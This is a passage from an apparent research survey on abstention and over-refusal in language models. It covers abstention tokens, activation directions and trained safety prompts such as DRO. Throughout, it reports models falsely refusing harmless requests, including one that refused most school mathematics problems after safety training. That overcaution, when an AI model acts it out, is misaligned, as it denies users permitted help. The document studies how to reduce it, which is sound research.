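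$\Pi$ is set to 0.5, so at most half of the target probability can move to the new token. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.5. Then $\lambda = 0.5 \times (1-0.4) = 0.3$, and the training target becomes 70% the right token and 30% the new one. When the model's top choice is right, $\lambda$ is zero, and an extra term penalises any probability on the new token. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in RCSP. RCSP gives every contrastive question the same abstention weight at a given point in training, while this rule sets the weight from the model's prediction.

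Cohen and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B by rewriting questions as sentences to complete.

| Method | TriviaQA, right of answers given | TriviaQA, right of all questions | PopQA, right of answers given | PopQA, right of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Threshold on token probability | 70.4% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| Semantic grouping of sampled answers | 68.5% | 52.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
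| New token | 72.5% | 52.0% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On TriviaQA, the trained model declined to answer 28% of the questions with no net loss of right answers, making it far more selective than RCSP ever was. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 64.5% of all questions to about 6%, but right answers also fell, from 35.5% to 20.5%. Grouping sampled answers by meaning, which requires no training, kept about as many right answers on both datasets but gave somewhat more wrong ones.

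This method takes much more computation than training a soft prompt, because Cohen and colleagues retrained all the model's weights on about a billion tokens. They list this computation as a limitation. Training was also fragile. Without the cap $\Pi$ and the penalty for false alarms, the model put most of its probability on the new token everywhere. Even with both, the two smallest models they tried, with 70 and 160 million parameters, became much worse at predicting text. They also examined 200 of the trained Mistral model's failures by hand, and in 68.5% of them the model gave the same wrong answer as it had before this training.

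A soft prompt can't add a token to a frozen model's vocabulary, but its training could still use the weighting rule, with an existing phrase as the abstention and that phrase's weight set from the frozen model's prediction. The only change to RCSP's loss would be that $\mu$ varies by question.

### Reading the signal instead of training it

A developer can also use the model's activations to decide whether to show a reply, without changing the reply itself. In *You Only Pass Once* (August 2026), Luo and colleagues compared this with training the model to make the decision. They tested whether each method could tell if a supplied passage contained the answer to a question, so the comparison concerns missing evidence rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

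One method records Qwen2.5-7B's activations at one middle layer when the model is asked whether a passage holds enough information to answer a question. Subtracting the average activation vector for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones gives a fixed direction $d$. A new question with activation vector $h$ gets the score $d \cdot h$, and the system abstains if the score is above a threshold. Computing the direction takes two averages and no gradient descent. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter to make the same judgement.

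Each test set had 1,000 answerable and 1,000 unanswerable questions, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The columns for other datasets show averages over the three remaining datasets.

| Tested on | Simply asking the model | Direction from other datasets | LoRA trained on other datasets | LoRA trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
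| SQuAD 2.0 | 85.6 | 84.6 | 73.3 | 89.2 |
| RepLiQA | 87.0 | 90.4 | 73.9 | 99.7 |
| MuSiQue, curated | 58.9 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 94.2 |
| MuSiQue, full | 53.5 | 69.3 | 57.5 | 81.6 |
| Average | 71.3 | 80.2 | 68.9 | 91.2 |

The LoRA adapter was clearly the best on its training dataset, but on new datasets it lost 22 points and did slightly worse than asking the model directly. The direction lost only 2.3 points. The pattern was the same on Mistral 7B and two smaller Qwen models, although on some of these the adapter roughly matched asking. Luo and colleagues conclude that training picks up features specific to one dataset, and that developers should therefore read the judgement from the model rather than train the model to produce it.

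The comparison favours the direction because its threshold was reset on each new dataset to the median score of unlabelled questions, while the LoRA adapter got no such adjustment. The median works well here because exactly half the questions were unanswerable. With that threshold, the direction would do worse in a service where only one question in twenty lacks an answer. Some of the adapter's weaker performance may come from a badly placed threshold rather than a poor ranking of questions. The direction's advantage over asking also comes mostly from MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and asking did slightly better on SQuAD 2.0.

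Their full system adds a component trained to improve the answers, using only answerable questions, as RCSP does with TriviaQA. Such training can suppress abstention. Used alone, the component largely stopped the model from abstaining, and only 15 to 55% of the model's replies were correct answers or correct abstentions. Adding the direction raised that share by 23 to 48 points in every setting. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the full system clearly beat the frozen model on RepLiQA (84.9% against 62.2%) and the curated MuSiQue set (72.1% against 62.5%), and roughly matched it on the other two.

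Training a model to give better answers can also weaken the signal measured along the direction. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a LoRA adapter trained to answer reasoning questions lowered the direction's AUROC from 96.2% to 81.1%. Luo and colleagues restored it to 96.2% with a small network trained, without answerability labels, to reconstruct the original activations from the altered ones. They didn't test a soft prompt, but one would change the activations too. A developer could use the same repair, or measure the signal in a second run without the soft prompt, which would roughly double the computation.

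## Over-refusal under written and trained prompts

A prompt that makes a model decline more often can also make it decline requests it should answer. Researchers have studied this side effect most closely in safety prompts, which tell a model to refuse harmful requests. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined the activations of eight open chat models to see how written safety prompts cause false refusals, then trained soft prompts to prevent them.

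### How a written safety prompt shifts a model

A safety prompt might help a model recognise harmful questions, or it might just make the model refuse more. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 100 pairs of "How to" questions, each with a harmful and a harmless question using the same verb. In one pair, the harmful question is how to capture someone against their will, and the harmless one is how to capture precious moments with a camera. The harmful and harmless questions are nearly the same length on average, so a model can't tell them apart by format or length.

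The models, all with 7 billion parameters, included Llama 2, Vicuna, Orca 2 and two versions of Mistral. Each model gave 20 replies to every question with no safety prompt, and 20 more with each of three written ones. For each of the 800 combinations of question and prompt, the researchers recorded the activation vector $x$ at the last input token in the top layer, just before the reply begins. They then reduced this vector to its position along the four directions in which such vectors varied most:

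$$g(x) = V^{\top}(x-a)$$

The columns of $V$ are the four directions, and $a$ centres the data. A logistic regression fitted to the observed refusals then predicts how likely the model is to refuse:

$$f_r(x) = w_r^{\top} g(x) + b_r$$

A higher $f_r$ means refusal is more likely. The fitted vector $w_r$ is the refusal direction, because moving activations along it raises the predicted chance of refusal.

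Harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups even with no safety prompt, and adding one didn't noticeably widen the gap. All three prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards refusal. The table gives averages over the eight models for the longest prompt, which Meta wrote for Llama 2.

| Measure | No safety prompt | Written safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions with at least one compliant reply in 20 | 37.0% | 5.4% |
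| Harmless questions with at least one refusal in 20 | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Refusals among all replies to harmless questions | 0.5% | 1.9% |

The figure usually quoted is the one in the second row, so a user who asked each question once would see far fewer refusals than that. The extra refusals also came mostly from models with heavy safety training. Llama 2 refused 21% of the harmless questions at least once with the prompt and 4% without it, while neither OpenChat model refused more than 2%.

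The finding that safety prompts don't improve recognition of harmful questions is less well supported. It rests mainly on inspecting plots, and the harmful and harmless questions were already far enough apart that a prompt had little room to improve the separation. The questions in each pair also share a verb but not a subject, so a model could separate kidnapping from holiday photos by topic, without representing harm.

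Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PsychoSafe*, found the same side effect in Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and larger open model. They used XSTest, which has 250 safe requests that look dangerous and 200 similar ones that are unsafe. Their detailed safety prompt raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but also raised refusals of safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. This happened even though the prompt included instructions to consider context and treat educational questions as harmless.

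Most of that change looks like a lower threshold for refusing. If the model's inclination to refuse follows bell curves of equal width for safe and unsafe requests, lowering the threshold until it refused 24% of the safe ones would have raised refusals of unsafe ones to about 74%, and the prompt did only slightly better. A LoRA adapter that Barmina and colleagues trained on supportive refusals had the opposite effect. It cut refusals of safe requests to 3.6%, but the model then refused only 17.0% of unsafe ones, so a low rate of false refusals means little by itself.

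### Training a prompt to push both ways

Zheng and colleagues call their remedy Directed Representation Optimization, or DRO. It starts from the embeddings of a written safety prompt and adjusts them while the model stays frozen. Let $x_0$ be the activation vector for a question under the written prompt and $x_\theta$ the vector under the trained one. The change along the refusal direction is

$$\Delta = f_r(x_\theta) - f_r(x_0) = w_r^{\top}\bigl(g(x_\theta)-g(x_0)\bigr)$$

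The loss penalises the uniform push towards refusal that written prompts produce. It is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for a harmful question and $-\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ for a harmless one, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both equal 0.69 before training, when $\Delta$ is zero. Moving both kinds of question by 2 towards refusal gives losses of 0.13 and 2.13, and their average of 1.13 is worse than no change. Moving the harmful question by 2 towards refusal and the harmless one by 2 away from it gives 0.13 for both.

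A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_h$, has the same form but uses a classifier fitted to harmfulness instead of refusal. These two losses control only four directions out of thousands, so training could damage everything else that the activations encode. A third term limits this:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_r + \mathcal{L}_h + 0.001\,\frac{\lVert U^{\top}(x_\theta-x_0)\rVert^2}{n}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the refusal loss, $U$ contains the remaining directions, and $n$ is the number of entries in $x$. Training needs only the 200 questions and their labels, not example replies.

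On 100 new harmless questions, the average rate of false refusals fell from 7.1% with the written prompt to 2.0% with DRO. The next table shows compliance with harmful requests on two tests, MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench. General quality is the percentage of replies to 100 ordinary instructions that GPT-3.5 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Safety prompt | Compliance, MaliciousInstruct | Compliance, AdvBench | General quality |
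|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 49.4% | 65.9 |
| Written | 9.8% | 10.3% | 62.5 |
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 5.0% | 6.8% | 56.3 |
| DRO | 1.6% | 1.4% | 63.5 |

The one-point gain in quality is too small to count as an improvement, since even with 800 independent comparisons, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. When Zheng and colleagues started from the other two written prompts, DRO lowered quality slightly, from 63.0 to 61.8 and from 62.6 to 59.6.

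Ordinary prompt tuning started from the same embeddings and used the same 200 questions. Its loss made the models' own good replies more probable and their bad ones less probable. This tuning lowered the quality score by six points, so the training objective clearly matters as well as the trained vectors. Removing the third term from DRO's loss lowered its quality score to 52.6, so that term seems to account for most of the difference. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tuning may need many more examples, and some general ones to stop the model from forgetting other skills.

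The training objective may have mattered little for false refusals, though. On Llama 2, Code Llama, Vicuna, Orca 2 and the older Mistral, the written prompt led to 53 refusals on 500 harmless questions. Ordinary tuning reduced that to 14 and DRO to 15. DRO without the refusal loss reduced it to 17, but the models then complied with 7.8% of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, nearly as many as with the written prompt. Pushing along the refusal direction therefore seems to have been necessary for refusing harmful requests but not for answering harmless ones.

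DRO barely changed the embeddings. When Zheng and colleagues mapped each trained vector to the nearest token in the vocabulary, 18 of the 24 prompts matched the original text exactly, and the other six differed by a few tokens.

The test of false refusals was also easy. The harmless test questions and the training questions came from the same process, which discarded any question that GPT-3.5 refused. All eight models date from 2023. The researchers detected refusals of harmless questions by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", a method they rejected for harmful questions because models refuse in too many different ways. Such a search can miss many refusals. On one set of replies to unsafe requests in *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), matching the opening words identified 53.5% as refusals, while a judge model identified 97.5%. If DRO changed how models phrase refusals, some of its apparent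 gain could come from refusals that the search missed.

### A newer trained prompt

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, train a soft prompt without fitting a refusal direction. They compare the activations at the last token of a request with and without the safety instruction, $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$, and compute

$$\lambda = \frac{\langle A_{\text{with}}, A_{\text{without}}\rangle}{\lVert A_{\text{without}}\rVert^2}$$

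If the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, as they did in these experiments, a value of 1 means that the instruction has almost no effect. The loss increases $\lambda$ for harmful requests and keeps it near 1 for harmless ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{harmful}} \lambda^2 \;+\; \rho \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{harmless}} (1-\lambda^2)^2$$

The weight $\rho$ sets how strongly training reduces the instruction's effect on harmless requests. Dherin and colleagues tried 16 values on Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, with 100 pairs of requests for training, 100 for choosing candidates and 100 for testing. They also used the same loss to search for ordinary text to append to the written instruction. The table gives the strongest version of each kind.

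| Safety instruction | Harmful requests complied with | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.53% | 11.59% |
| Written | 13.81% | 19.59% |
| Soft prompt | 9.95% | 15.55% |
| Written, plus unconstrained text found by search | 11.00% | 16.00% |
| Written, plus readable text found by search | 10.85% | 18.77% |

The soft prompt improved on the written instruction in both columns, although the model still refused more harmless requests than it did with no instruction. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, a model with no instruction that refused 15.55% of harmless requests would refuse about 79% of harmful ones. The model with the soft prompt refused 90%, so the prompt did more than shift a threshold. The unconstrained text was nearly as good, so most of the gain seems to come from the loss and not from allowing vectors outside the vocabulary.

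These gains are uncertain. The 95% interval for the soft prompt's reduction in false refusals is 1.1 to 7.0 points. It accounts for variation across repeated replies to the same 100 requests, but not for variation from the choice of requests. Dherin and colleagues also picked the strongest of 11 candidates based on test results, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

A poorly chosen weight can cause many more false refusals than a written instruction. With small values of $\rho$, compliance with harmful requests fell below 2%, but the model refused over half of the harmless ones. Training every embedding of a longer instruction also overfitted and increased false refusals on the test requests. DRO seemed to give larger reductions than this method but to generalise less well. No version worked well on every outside benchmark.

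### Why harmless requests look harmful

Prompts act on tendencies that a model learned in earlier training, and several 2026 studies trace false refusals to that training. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained to refuse a harmful request also learns to associate refusal with the harmless phrases in the request. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains "Can you help me" and "create a video", and either phrase may later contribute to a false refusal.

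To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training requests and keep everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open the cabinet legally and retrieve them. They then rewrote the harmless versions to be less and less like the originals. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 refused them.

| Harmless request | Before safety training | After safety training |
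|---|---|---|
| Training request without its harmful intent | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Refusals became less common as the resemblance weakened, which fits the explanation. In a related test, Llama 2's activations were also closer to those for the triggers on harmless requests it refused than on harmless requests it answered.

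Xue and colleagues then used 248 of these harmless versions as examples of requests to answer, in place of about 22,000 general instructions. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse, Llama 3 refused 17% of requests before any safety training, 59% after training with the harmless versions, and nearly 100% after training with the general instructions. The model trained with the harmless versions also complied with more harmful requests on one benchmark, 8.0% instead of 1.4%. The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the model trained with general instructions was so damaged that it refused 96% of school mathematics problems. Still, a developer training a soft prompt could also choose harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. Zheng and colleagues did this only in part, by matching the verbs.

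The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that training on stock refusal statements makes models rely on superficial cues, such as the word "shoot" in a question about photography. Training only on the reasons for refusing reduced false refusals and kept safety about the same. A soft prompt trained to output a fixed "I don't know" could plausibly pick up superficial cues too, though they didn't test that.

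Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked at where Llama 2 7B loses the distinction between harmful requests and the harmless ones that models tend to refuse. The two formed distinct groups at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. Zheng and colleagues found clear separation at the top layer, but their harmless questions were much easier, which may explain the difference. The overlap also appeared in a two-dimensional plot, so the groups may still be separate in the full activation space. If the overlap is real, a loss on middle layers might work better for difficult requests than DRO's loss on the top layer.

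According to Chen, Hao and colleagues, the training updates also favour refusal. Updates from different harmful examples are very similar and add up along a few directions. These directions are closer to the updates that would teach the model to refuse a borderline harmless request than to those that would teach it to answer. The researchers therefore remove the shared directions from the updates for borderline harmless requests, and add a loss that separates the activations for these requests from those for harmful ones.

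The experiments used LoRA adapters, not prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, Llama 2 7B answered 26% of the requests before training, 66% after ordinary training on the same examples and 77% with the full method. Ordinary training therefore gave about four-fifths of the gain, probably because the training data included 100 borderline harmless requests with helpful answers. Safety on a standard test was 96% in all three cases.

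*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) separates the signal that a request is harmful from the later step that makes the model more likely to refuse. Harmless requests that models refused had stronger harm signals than harmless ones they answered, and usually produced a stronger tendency to refuse too. A prompt that only weakens this tendency might therefore leave the model still mistaking harmless requests for harmful ones.

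### Refusing harm and declining for lack of knowledge

False refusals are only indirect evidence about needless abstention on factual questions, because refusing a harmless question counts as a mistake whether or not the model could have answered correctly. Zheng and colleagues didn't check whether the answers to their harmless questions were right, and a model that invented every answer would have had no false refusals.

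The two behaviours may also depend on different activations. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Joad and colleagues that refusal involves several internal directions. None of these studies compares refusal directions with the one Luo and colleagues fitted to missing evidence, so a prompt that corrects one behaviour could leave the other unchanged.

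Refusals learned from harmful requests can still spread to questions of fact or skill. The Llama 3 model that refused 96% of school mathematics problems had refused none of them before its safety training, so the refusals presumably didn't come from uncertainty about arithmetic. A test that treats every "I cannot" as an admission of ignorance would count them as abstentions. Written prompts can also mix refusal with abstention. The Llama 2 safety prompt also tells the model not to share false information if it doesn't know the answer, but Zheng and colleagues measured the prompt's effect only on harmful requests, "How to" questions and general instructions.

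The finding most likely to carry over is that a written instruction pushes every question towards the same response. Something similar happens in abstention inflation, where an extra answer option makes models decline problems they could solve. A developer could adapt DRO by replacing its harmful questions with ones the model gets wrong and its harmless questions with ones it gets right. The adapted method would need to be tested on factual questions, since even RCSP, which was trained to abstain, rarely did so. It would also depend on the model's activations differing, before the reply begins, between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong. That distinction is probably harder to detect than the one between harmful and harmless questions.
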